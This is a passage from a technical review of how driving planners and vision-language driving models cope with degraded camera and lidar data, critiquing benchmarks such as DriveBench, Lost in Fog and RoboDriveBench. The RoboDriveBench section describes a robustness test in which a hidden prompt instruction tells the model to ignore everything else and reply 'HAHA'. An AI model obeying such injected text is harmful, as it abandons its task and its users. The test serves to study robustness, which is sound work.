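Street images recorded on an earlier, clear day are unaffected when the car's sensors degrade. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives a planner access to such images. In its motivating example, snow on the lens hides a stop sign from the camera, but the sign is plainly visible in the stored image.

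Before any driving takes place, PriorEye collects a Google Street View image for every 5 metres of lane and converts each one into a vector. The collection takes up 939 megabytes for about 6.5 square kilometres. On the road, the system finds the car's lane, follows the navigation command along the map and retrieves the 20 vectors for the next 100 metres. The planner's features attend to these vectors, and a learned gate decides how much of the result to add:

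S′ = S + G·S̃

Here S is the planner's original features, S̃ is the information gathered from memory, and G is the gate, between 0 and 1. The memory also contains learned vectors that are the same everywhere, which the planner can attend to when the stored images do not fit the scene.

Yeon and colleagues laid pictures of real lens dirt over the camera images in NAVSIM's hard split, which combines difficult recordings with synthetic views from slightly different positions. They tested GTRS-Dense, a planner that scores a large set of candidate paths, with and without PriorEye.

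| Lens | GTRS-Dense | With PriorEye | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 | 5.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 | 5.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 | 3.5 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 | 5.6 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 | 11.8 |

PriorEye's stored images helped the planner most in heavy mud, where the gain was about three times as large as with a clean lens. In frost, the gain was no larger than with a clean lens, so the images improved the planner without making it more robust to frost.

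PriorEye improved results on clean data, but it lowered planners' scores for avoiding at-fault collisions in the synthetic part of the test. GTRS-Dense's collision score fell from 91.2 to 89.5, while its progress score rose from 68.8 to 77.1. For another planner, DrivoR, the collision score fell from 91.8 to 87.2. Stored images show lanes, signs and crossings but not the cars and pedestrians on the road today, and they may make the planner more likely to keep driving. PriorEye also adds 9 milliseconds to the 58 that GTRS-Dense needs per frame.

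Yeon and colleagues tested the effect of wrong stored images by replacing the correct ones with images from a place 500 metres away. The score fell from 48.6 to 45.3, still slightly above the 44.9 of the planner without PriorEye. The share of attention on the general-purpose vectors rose from 29% to 97%, so the planner made little use of the wrong images. With the wrong images, a version without those vectors fell to 38.5, well below the planner without PriorEye.

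Images from a different street are probably easy to recognise as wrong. An old picture of the right street, taken before roadworks or before a stop sign went up, would match the scene almost everywhere, so the planner might keep using it. Yeon and colleagues tested dirty lenses and wrong images separately, but the gate compares the memory with the planner's current features, and a muddy lens would spoil that comparison.

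### Faults that affect several sensors together

Routers and gates shift weight from a bad sensor to a better one, but in heavy snow there may not be a better one. Zhang and colleagues simulated weather that degrades camera images and lidar data at the same time. At the second-highest severity of snow, a camera-only detector scored 0.0, BEVFusion 7.0 and CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, 11.9. On clean data, BEVFusion had beaten CenterPoint by more than ten points, so the useless images evidently interfered with what the lidar could still detect. Grace-BEV removed this interference but scored 12.1, hardly better than lidar alone.

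Fog gave the opposite result. At the highest severity, BEVFusion scored 50.0 and CenterPoint 34.7, so the cameras still made up for lost lidar points.

Sensors can also disagree even when each delivers good data. If the camera images arrive a tenth of a second late, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres a second appears half a metre apart in the camera and lidar features. A camera knocked out of position causes a similar mismatch. Zhang and colleagues tested rotations of up to 5 degrees combined with shifts of up to half a metre, and delays of up to three frames. Grace-BEV remained more accurate than BEVFusion throughout, but both lost accuracy as the errors grew.

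### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla builds its driverless cars around cameras, while Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, once called lidar a fool's errand, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026).

The main technical argument for using only cameras is that people drive with their eyes, so images must contain enough information for driving. On this view, driving systems need a better model, not another sensor. Cameras also cost less. The results above add another argument, because every extra sensor needs calibration and its data can conflict with the others, and two badly combined sensors can perform worse than one alone.

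According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Waymo co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov considers cameras reasonable for driver assistance or for roughly matching a human driver. But he argues that a driverless service has to be much safer than a human driver, and that with weak sensing, safety stops improving before it reaches that level. A better model can't fix failures caused by low light, dust or blocked lenses, because the information never reaches it. In his example, a branch caught in a Waymo car's wipers covered a camera lens, and the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot.

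Dolgov's argument is strong for blocked lenses. Grace-BEV's results without cameras and VG-SAF's results with camera faults both show that a second sensor can compensate for much of the loss if the developers trained the model for that failure. The argument is weaker for heavy snow, which can disable the lidar too.

Waymo (2026) says that more than 200 million miles of driving have settled the question in favour of using several types of sensor. That record is good evidence that a multi-sensor car can drive safely at scale, but it doesn't show that a camera-only car can't. TechRadar puts Tesla's driverless total at only 380,000 miles, and the two companies also use different software and drive in different places, so comparing their crash rates cannot isolate the effect of lidar.

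Waymo's record also provides little evidence about end-to-end models. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) against relying on a single end-to-end system, because even the best models still hallucinate. More sensors would not prevent an error that arises inside the model.

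## How language-based driving models behave on degraded images

Developers hope that language will help a driving model in conditions that are rare in its training data. Hu and colleagues describe planners without language as fragile in such conditions. Vision-language models have trained on huge collections of images and text from outside driving, which probably include many examples of fog, snow and dirty lenses. They can also reason in words, so a model that recognises fog might conclude that the fog could hide a stopped car, and plan to slow down.

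A possible drawback of this training is that a model can write sensible text about a street that its cameras don't show. "Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead" is good advice in almost any scene, so a model can write it without a camera image. VAD could rely on the car's measured speed when its cameras went blank, and a language model can also rely on the wording of the question.

### Good scores with black images

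Xie and colleagues designed DriveBench to find out how much models' answers to driving questions depend on the images. It has 20,498 question-answer pairs, 19,200 frames and 17 settings: clean images, 15 camera corruptions, and black images, which leave the model with only the text of the question. They tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, open general-purpose models such as Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, and two models tuned for driving, DriveLM and Dolphins.

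Perception questions are about what an object is doing, and prediction questions are about what it will do next. Planning questions are about what the car should do, and behaviour questions are about how it will steer and change speed. Another language model, GPT-3.5, scored the answers out of 100 and gave credit for the explanation as well as the answer. Each cell below gives the score with clean images, the average score over the 15 corruptions, and the score with black images.

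| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 |
| InternVL2 | 32.4 / 32.7 / 33.6 | 45.5 / 37.9 / 48.9 | 53.3 / 55.3 / 34.6 | 54.6 / 40.8 / 20.1 |
| DriveLM | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |
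| Dolphins | 9.6 / 10.8 / 11.0 | 32.7 / 29.9 / 40.0 | 52.9 / 53.8 / 61.0 | 8.8 / 8.3 / 11.9 |

Planning scores barely depend on the images. Across all 12 models, they average 51.9 with clean images, 52.2 with corrupted images and 47.4 with black ones.

Xie and colleagues conclude that scores without images stay close to those with clean images. That is true of GPT-4o, but it is too strong a claim for the prediction task, where the 12-model average falls from 40.7 with clean images to 24.4 without any, and a few models' scores collapse. With corrupted images the average is 37.8, only about 18% of the way down to the no-image score, so the corrupted images evidently still helped the models.

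Multiple-choice accuracy does not depend on how well a model writes its explanation. On perception questions with three options, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. The largest Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 54.5% to 17.5%. Guessing would score about 33%, so these two models may often have declined to choose, although a fixed preference for a wrong option would look the same. If they did decline, that was the right response to a black image, and a benchmark that counts every refusal as an error penalises behaviour a car needs.

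People correctly answered 93.3% of the perception questions about clean images. On behaviour questions, image corruption lowered their score from 69.5 to 54.1, a much larger drop than for most of the models.

### How a model can guess

If most of a benchmark's questions have the same correct answer, its scores can completely hide the effect of degraded images. DriveBench takes its questions from the DriveLM question set, where "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of the behaviour questions. A model that always gives this answer scores about 78.6% on them, even in fog. Tuning a model on these questions also trains it to favour that answer. Xie and colleagues therefore resampled the questions to spread the answers more evenly.

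The questions still contained some clues after the resampling. They identify an object by its camera and position in the image, and a model can guess from these what the object is doing. With black images, the smaller Qwen2-VL's answers varied with the stated position.

The marking was another weakness. A planning answer has no single correct wording, so generic advice can get a good mark. When Xie and colleagues gave the marking model details of the actual scene, the gaps between the marks for good and bad answers widened.

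### Recognising a bad image

The models seldom mentioned a corruption unless the question included it. When Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects on a snowy day, accuracy fell for most models, and models more often answered that the image was too poor to judge. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on darkened images, and that of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, fell by almost 20 on average.

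Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had some awareness of the corruption all along. But the wording of a question that mentions a crashed camera could by itself lead a model to express doubt. Asking the model to name the corruption provides better evidence. The smaller Qwen2-VL answered 77% of the weather questions correctly, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 70%, and DriveLM only 21%. Even so, LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" under every corruption, so its ability to name the problem did not affect its driving answers.

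### The RoboSense Challenge

Newer models and methods score higher on this kind of test, though it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better visual perception. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a robotics competition with a language track that builds on DriveBench. The organisers' baseline, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, scored 43.5 out of 100. The winning team scored 61.0 with InternVL3, a model of similar size.

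The winners first trained InternVL3 on answers and written reasoning that a larger model generated. They then tuned it on a more balanced mix of questions, including some about corruptions, and chose each answer by a vote across several versions of the model. Another prize-winning team trained on DriveBench's 15 corruptions. Kong and colleagues conclude that the most stable systems combined training on written reasoning with training on corrupted images.

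In the final round, the winning team scored 57.7 on free-text questions about objects, compared with the baseline's 21.7, and also did much better on free-text planning questions. On multiple-choice perception questions it did worse than the baseline, at 53.1% against 78.6%. A language model marked the free-text answers, and Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* that longer answers tended to get higher marks. Some of the gains may therefore come from writing answers in a style the model marks highly.

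Yu and colleagues finished fourth with a method that would not work in a real car, because it gave the model nuScenes annotations listing the objects in the scene, with each one's type, distance and state of motion. The model was told to treat the list as complete, and could read there about a pedestrian that the corrupted image hid. In the team's own tests, adding the object list and marked-up images raised the overall score only from 56.9 to 58.2, while instructions tailored to each type of question raised it to 67.4. The team's official leaderboard score for the same round is lower, at 52.9, mainly because its prediction score there is 49.6, compared with 85.4 in its own tests.

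Yu and colleagues also report 96% accuracy under severe corruption. This figure appears to come from questions about the corruption itself, and other results in their paper show that scores on such questions are a poor guide to how well the model answers driving questions. When they told the model to reason from the point where the road's edges converge, its score on corruption questions rose from 82.7 to 95.2, but its score on planning questions about the whole scene fell from 52.2 to 38.6.

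### More recent models and real weather

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five newer models with glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches on the lens. The results depended heavily on the type of question. On questions from French driving-theory tests, which also draw on knowledge of the rules, no model lost more than about two percentage points. On questions about counting and locating objects, Qwen3.5 fell from 42.1% to 29.5% in glare but only to 40.6% in fog. Alpamayo-1.5 fell from 50.0% to between 43.6% and 47.4%, depending on the corruption. DriveFusionQA, a model tuned for driving questions, scored slightly higher with every corruption than on clean images.

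The models' confidence was a poor indicator of these errors. Mammen and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Qwen3.5, the gap was 49.5 percentage points on clean images and 63.4 in glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare, while its accuracy fell by almost 13 points.

Using Alpamayo-1.5's own attention to bring out relevant parts of the image raised its accuracy on the theory questions by about seven points, but the gain was as large on clean images as on corrupted ones. The model did slightly worse with this method on questions that depend on movement over time.

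All these corruptions are image filters, whereas *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings made in real fog, rain, sleet and snow. It gave the models lidar and radar data, drawn as overhead pictures, along with the camera images. Many models chose cautious actions but could not reliably identify where the danger was or which of several paths was safe. A model can learn from text that slowing down is often right in bad weather, but to choose a safe path around a half-hidden lorry, it has to know where the lorry is.

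A model's accuracy on questions about a scene is also a poor guide to how well it plans a path. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used clean images to ask 13 models which objects affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the error of the planned path. Alpamayo-1.5 got only 37% of the questions right, below the 46% expected from guessing, yet its path error was the fourth lowest.

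### "Lost in Fog"

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA measured the planned paths directly. They tested their company's Alpamayo R1, the 10-billion-parameter predecessor of Alpamayo-1.5. It too writes a reason for its plan, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking, and it plans 6.4 seconds ahead with 64 waypoints. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, once with clean images and once with each of eight corruptions, for almost 18,000 runs.

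With clean images, the mean error was 2.00 metres, compared with 6.32 metres for driving straight at constant speed. The table also includes a second set of errors from the paper's experiment on suppressing the reasons. The noise level is the typical change in a pixel's brightness on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images | Mean error (m) | Mean error, second set (m) | Reason changed | Path moved more than "5 m" |
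|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | 2.01 | – | – |
| Noise 10 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 2.02 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Dark | 2.06 | 2.04 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Bright | 2.06 | 2.03 | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Noise 30 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 2.09 | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise 50 | 2.16 | 2.10 | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise 70 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Most of the increases in error are too small to interpret. The two sets of figures describe the same model with the same corruptions, so they should agree, but they differ by 0.10 metres for noise 30. In the first set, six of the eight corruptions raised the error by less than this difference. In the second set, noise 30 gives a lower error than clean images. The increase at noise 70 is clear in both sets, and the one at noise 50 is probably real.

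Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the errors at the four noise levels and offer a rule of thumb that every 10 units of noise add about 0.05 metres of error. But the error rises by 0.06, 0.09 and then 0.14 metres from one level to the next, which suggests that it grows faster as noise increases. The straight line could therefore underestimate the error at higher noise levels.

The increase in error also varied by situation. When following another vehicle, the model had its lowest error on clean images, at 1.75 metres, but one of the largest increases on degraded images, up to 0.34 metres. In scenes with stop signals, error rose by up to 0.36 metres. In one example, the model's stated reason changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to continuing because nothing needed attention. Both explanations were worded with equal confidence, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj found no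 sign that the model's text became more tentative when its images were bad.

### What "5 metres" means

Priyadershi and Frtunikj warn that at noise 70, 70.6% of paths moved by more than 5 metres, enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed. Their definition of this distance does not support the warning. It appears to combine all 64 waypoints into one number:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

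Here dₜ is the distance between the clean-image path and the corrupted-image path at waypoint t. If every waypoint shifts by the same distance d, then D = 8d, so a D of 5 metres means a shift of about 0.6 metres at each waypoint. For the same D, a gap that grows steadily from zero reaches about 1.1 metres at the last waypoint. For comparison, a motorway lane is roughly 3.5 metres wide, though the shift may be forwards or backwards instead of sideways.

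The paper's results confirm that D can't be an average distance per waypoint. D averages about 10.2 metres over all the corrupted runs, but the clean and corrupted paths can't have been more than about 4.1 metres apart on average, because they averaged about 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the human path.

The main finding is that the paths moved 5.3 times as far when the stated reason changed as when it stayed the same, with an average D of 21.8 metres compared with 4.1. D combines the shifts at all the waypoints, so these averages correspond to typical shifts of only 2.7 and 0.5 metres per waypoint, though a 2.7-metre shift is still serious if it is sideways. The ratio does not depend on how D combines the waypoints, provided the shifts have a similar shape in both cases.

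These shifts also explain how heavy fog could move almost half the paths by more than the threshold but raise the mean error by only 0.09 metres. Many of the paths must have moved closer to the human path, or to another position about equally far from it.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* found that blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo R1's waypoints by an average of 3.24 metres, so the model does use its cameras. The corruptions in *Lost in Fog*, which did not test blank images, moved the waypoints much less, by an average of at most about 1.3 metres. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different clips.

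Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard methods of cleaning up the images, such as blurring away noise, and none gave a statistically significant improvement. The methods seemed to help where D had been above 30 metres before cleaning and to do harm where it had been below 10. The two researchers recommend applying such methods only when degradation is severe. But extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated, so the same pattern could appear even if the methods did nothing.

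### Changed explanations as an alarm

If changed explanations accompany changed paths, a monitor could sound an alarm whenever the explanation changes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted even a one-word difference as a changed explanation, and called a path unsafe if D was above 5 metres. Harmless rewording was apparently rare, since 98.9% of the changed explanations named a different action or object.

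Over all eight corruptions, 83% of the alarm's warnings were for "unsafe" paths (its precision), and it caught 65% of such paths (its recall). It also went off for 10% of the paths that stayed within the limit.

The alarm caught a larger share of unsafe paths when fewer paths were unsafe. With noise 10, it would catch about 295 of the 375 unsafe paths and give 66 false warnings. With noise 70, it would catch about 890 of 1,410 and miss more than 500. Precision was still 85% at noise 70, but an alarm that went off at random would have had a precision of about 71%, because 70.6% of those paths were unsafe.

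"Unsafe" here means only that the path moved, and some of these paths may have been at least as safe as the originals. The test gives no collision rates. The alarm also compares each explanation with one from a clean copy of the same image, which a car in fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing explanations from successive frames, or training a small model to predict large path changes from the explanations. They have not yet tested either idea. Alarms that check the sensor data or the model's features don't depend on the explanations.

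### Whether the stated reason guides the path

Reasons and paths could change together because the reason guides the path, or because the same damaged image features affect both. Across the eight corruptions, the share of changed reasons correlates at 0.99 with the average movement of the path. A common cause would produce this correlation, since stronger corruption would disturb both outputs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as correlational.

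Random sampling may also be a common cause. The model chooses each word partly at random, and even with the random seed fixed, as it was here, a tiny change in the image can still change which word it picks. Even the mildest noise changed 18% of the reasons while leaving the mean error almost unchanged. Comparing two runs on clean images with different seeds would show how often the reasons change without any corruption, but the paper does not include this comparison.

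The experiment that suppressed the reasons comes closer to testing cause and effect. With reasons, the mean error was 11.8% lower on average (2.06 metres instead of 2.33) and lower in all nine conditions. But the researchers suppressed the reasons by limiting the model's text to one token instead of 512. The model had learned to plan after writing a reason, so cutting the text this short could itself have made the path worse.

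The coupling study tested this possibility on clean images by replacing the reason with meaningless filler of the same length. For Alpamayo R1, deleting the reason moved the path 0.22 metres more than a harmless rewording did, while the filler moved it only 0.03 metres more than the rewording did. At least some of the benefit in *Lost in Fog* may therefore come from having text in the expected place, regardless of its meaning.

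Writing reasons gave the model no extra protection against corrupted images. It lowered the error by 0.30 metres on clean images and by an average of 0.28 metres on corrupted ones. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the error grew 15% more slowly with noise when the model wrote reasons, but this depends on fitting a line to the four noise levels without the clean images. From clean images to noise 70, the error rose by 0.22 metres both with and without reasons.

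A more direct test is to rewrite the model's reason while keeping the images the same. The coupling study did this with four models and subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording. For Alpamayo-1.5, a reason with a different driving decision moved the path by up to 0.64 metres, or 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, so the text has some influence on this model, but far less than the images do. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to most changes in its meaning.

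A model's stated reason can match its path without influencing it. On nuScenes, AutoVLA's path ended on the side named in its reason in 187 of 202 cases. Yet replacing its decision with one from another scene moved the path only 0.01 metres more than a harmless rewording did. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the stated direction and the path.

For Alpamayo-1.5, the stated direction matched the path in 71 of 155 cases, slightly worse than a coin toss. This figure may understate the agreement, because the test used only the path's endpoint. Many of Alpamayo's reasons describe small moves around an obstacle, and a car that moves left around a parked lorry may be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later.

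When the researchers edited the images to remove an object that an explanation had mentioned, the new explanation no longer mentioned it, so the explanations depended on the camera images. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre that the new explanation described.

Training can improve a driving model's planned path without improving its explanation for that path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene. After the training, the model often planned better paths even where its explanation was unchanged or worse. Foutter and colleagues then rewarded a model for explanations that fitted the images, the stated decision and the path. In artificially altered scenes, this model's responses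 to the changes were better than an existing model's by a factor of 1.6.

Chembu and colleagues found no influence when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, but they tested only one scene. The larger coupling study is better evidence, and it suggests a weak influence that varies by model.

Both of these tests used clean images. In fog, the text might matter more because the images contain less information, or it might matter less if the model relies on the car's recent motion instead. Researchers could test this by running the model on a foggy image but inserting the reason it wrote for the clear version. If the path moved back towards the clear-weather plan, the reason would be affecting the path. If the path stayed where it was, the fog would be changing the path and the explanation separately.

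## Language-based and other planners compared under the same corruptions

Few studies have run language-based planners and ordinary end-to-end planners on the same corrupted data. The most direct comparison is RoboDriveBench, a benchmark that Liao, Qi and colleagues introduced in *RoboDriveVLM* in December 2025. They conclude that language-based planners are more robust to sensor corruption, but much of the large difference in relative scores comes from how those scores work and from what the models receive besides images.

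### The benchmark and its two scores

RoboDriveBench corrupts the nuScenes validation set with darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur, each at three severities. Liao and colleagues apply matching corruptions to the lidar data, except for darkness, which does not affect lidar. They leave the radar data clean.

The paper gives 5,689 frames for each corruption, but two digits were probably swapped and the correct number is 5,869. The paper's total of 64,559 test cases for 11 corruptions (these six and five that alter the text prompt) is exactly 11 times 5,869.

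The test covers seven systems. UniAD and VAD use only cameras and no language. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA are language-based and also use only cameras. The other three are versions of the team's language-based planner, RoboDriveVLM: one with only cameras, one that adds lidar and radar, and one that also adapts to the corrupted data.

A language model that writes its waypoints as text sometimes writes something that is not a path. The usual scoring leaves such frames out of both L2 error and collision rate, so a model can look better by failing on difficult frames. Liao and colleagues therefore define two relative scores with a penalty, called mean corruption L2 (MCL2) and mean corruption collision (MCC):

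MCL2 = (L2 error on corrupted data / L2 error on clean data) × (1 + invalid outputs / all frames)

MCC = (collision rate on corrupted data / collision rate on clean data) × (1 + invalid outputs / all frames)

A score of 100% means the planner did as well as on clean data. If its L2 error rises from 0.40 to 0.60 metres and a tenth of its outputs are invalid, its MCL2 is 1.5 × 1.1, or 165%.

The penalty for failing to produce a valid path is mild. In one test, the prompt contained a hidden instruction to ignore everything else and reply "HAHA". The version of RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar then produced no valid path for 2,916 frames, about half the total. Its MCC was still only 101%, because it had fewer collisions on the remaining frames than on the full clean set.

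### The results

Each cell gives the L2 error in metres, followed by the collision rate in per cent, averaged over the three severities.

| System | Clean | Dark | Bright | Snow | Fog | Rain | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.84 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.52 | 1.05 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.59 | 1.18 / 1.18 |
| VAD | 0.72 / 0.22 | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.74 / 0.32 | 1.11 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
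| DriveVLM | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.45 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 / 0.58 | 1.09 / 0.55 | 1.08 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 0.58 | 1.08 / 0.57 | 1.09 / 0.57 | 1.09 / 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.52 / 0.21 | 0.53 / 0.22 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.57 / 0.25 | 0.41 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.41 / 0.17 | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.40 / 0.16 |
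| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.19 | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.14 |

The relative scores for the same runs, MCL2 followed by MCC, are percentages:

| System | Dark | Bright | Snow | Fog | Rain | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 127 / 269 | 124 / 400 | 159 / 531 | 123 / 431 | 138 / 454 | 179 / 908 |
| VAD | 107 / 205 | 103 / 145 | 154 / 405 | 104 / 136 | 113 / 241 | 133 / 282 |
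| DriveVLM | 123 / 173 | 117 / 155 | 124 / 170 | 116 / 153 | 111 / 160 | 112 / 133 |
| OpenEMMA | 115 / 96 | 114 / 91 | 116 / 100 | 114 / 100 | 115 / 98 | 115 / 93 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 153 / 172 | 130 / 142 | 114 / 116 | 145 / 159 | 121 / 113 | 123 / 121 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 144 / 172 | 104 / 109 | 106 / 120 | 105 / 122 | 104 / 129 | 103 / 109 |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 128 / 136 | 108 / 93 | 113 / 93 | 113 / 100 | 108 / 100 | 108 / 100 |

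The most striking result is UniAD's under motion blur, where its L2 error rises from 0.66 to 1.18 metres (179% of the clean value) and its collision rate from 0.13% to 1.18% (908%). The 908% figure is in the motion-blur column, though the paper's text attributes it to extreme weather. UniAD's worst weather result is 531%, in snow.

The error in metres and the collision rate in per cent are both 1.18, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Liao and colleagues break down the results by severity only for the language-based systems, so there is no second set of figures to check these against.

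### What the relative scores hide

In fog, UniAD and OpenEMMA have nearly the same collision rate (0.56% and 0.57%, or about 33 of 5,869 frames each), but UniAD's MCC is 431% and OpenEMMA's is 99.5%. OpenEMMA scores better because its collision rate was already 0.58% in clear weather. VAD's collision rate in fog is 0.30%, about half of OpenEMMA's, but its MCC is worse, at 136%.

This kind of ratio measures how much a corruption worsens a planner's performance. It is little help in judging which planner is safer in fog, since a planner that performs poorly even without the corruption can still get a good ratio.

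The ratio is also unstable when the clean rate is tiny. If we treat UniAD's 0.13% as a simple proportion, it is seven or eight frames. It could easily have been five or eleven by chance, which would have made UniAD's score in fog about 660% or 300%.

The rule for counting collisions matters even more. Li and colleagues report the same clean L2 errors for the released UniAD and VAD models, 0.66 and 0.72 metres, but collision rates of 0.62% and 0.54%. They explain in an appendix that the common scoring code averages over waypoints, so a path that hits something at one of its six waypoints counts as only a sixth of a collision. Their own code counts the whole path as a collision, uses a finer grid and accounts for the car's changing heading. If stricter scoring added 0.49 percentage points to both UniAD's clean and foggy collision rates in RoboDriveBench, its MCC in fog would drop from 431%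 to 169%.

Other tests of UniAD also show a much smaller increase. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the most severe fog filter raised its collision rate from 0.29% to 0.32%, or 110% of the clean rate. The fog filters differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but 431% clearly does not hold for UniAD across tests.

### Whether language made the planners more robust

Neither the language-based planners nor the others performed consistently better under corruption. In darkness, brightness and fog, VAD had fewer collisions than DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, and its L2 error grew by a smaller percentage than DriveVLM's. The L2 error of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, which is language-based, rose by 53% in darkness and 45% in fog, about twice the percentage increase for UniAD. Averaged over all six corruptions, OpenEMMA's collision rate was 0.56% and VAD's was 0.52%.

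Liao and colleagues attribute the weaker results of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA to their step-by-step reasoning, in which an early misreading of the scene can distort everything that follows. This is plausible, but the MCL2 scores are evidence against it. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM skips these steps, and its MCL2 was worse than that of both reasoning models under five of the six corruptions.

The tested versions of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA also differ from those their developers released. Liao and colleagues rebuilt both on LLaVA-Interleave, the vision-language model they used for RoboDriveVLM, and trained each on about 30,000 nuScenes samples. This makes the language-based systems easier to compare with one another, but the results are weaker evidence about the originals.

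*DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that vision-language models are weak at spatial reasoning. Its authors therefore also built a version that works alongside a conventional driving system, and ran that version on a production car. The rebuilt DriveVLM works without a conventional system. It was trained only on the planning step, because nuScenes has no labels for the scene descriptions and analyses that come before it. The original *OpenEMMA* (2024) was a framework for using existing pretrained models, whereas the rebuilt version is a single model trained to predict speed and curvature.

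Both rebuilt systems receive the car's past motion, which the image corruptions don't affect. DriveVLM gets two seconds of past positions, and OpenEMMA gets five seconds of past speed and curvature. UniAD and VAD also have some access to the car's motion, but their clean L2 errors match those of the released versions. Those versions use ego status in the bird's-eye-view stage but not in the planner.

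OpenEMMA is especially well shielded from bad images. It first describes the scene, the main objects and the intended manoeuvre in words. According to the paper's formula, the next step then predicts future speed and curvature from the past values and these descriptions, without the image itself. Simple arithmetic turns the predictions into a path:

θₜ = θ₀ + Σ kᵢ·sᵢ·Δt

xₜ = x₀ + Σ sᵢ·cos θᵢ·Δt, yₜ = y₀ + Σ sᵢ·sin θᵢ·Δt

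Here s is the speed, k the curvature, θ the heading, Δt the time between steps, and x and y the car's position. If the model repeats a past speed and zero curvature, the path runs straight ahead at that speed, no matter how thick the fog is.

OpenEMMA's results fit this explanation. Across all 18 combinations of corruption and severity, its L2 error stays between 1.07 and 1.11 metres, and it is slightly lower in the most severe fog than in the mildest. With clean images and the original prompt, the error is lower, at 0.95 metres, but image damage is unlikely to explain the gap. When Liao and colleagues altered only the prompt and left the images clean, the error was still between 1.06 and 1.10 metres, so something else may have differed in the clean run.

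Even an error of 0.95 metres is poor, because Li and colleagues' rule of driving straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, apparently on the same scale. OpenEMMA's stability is therefore weak evidence that it understands foggy scenes.

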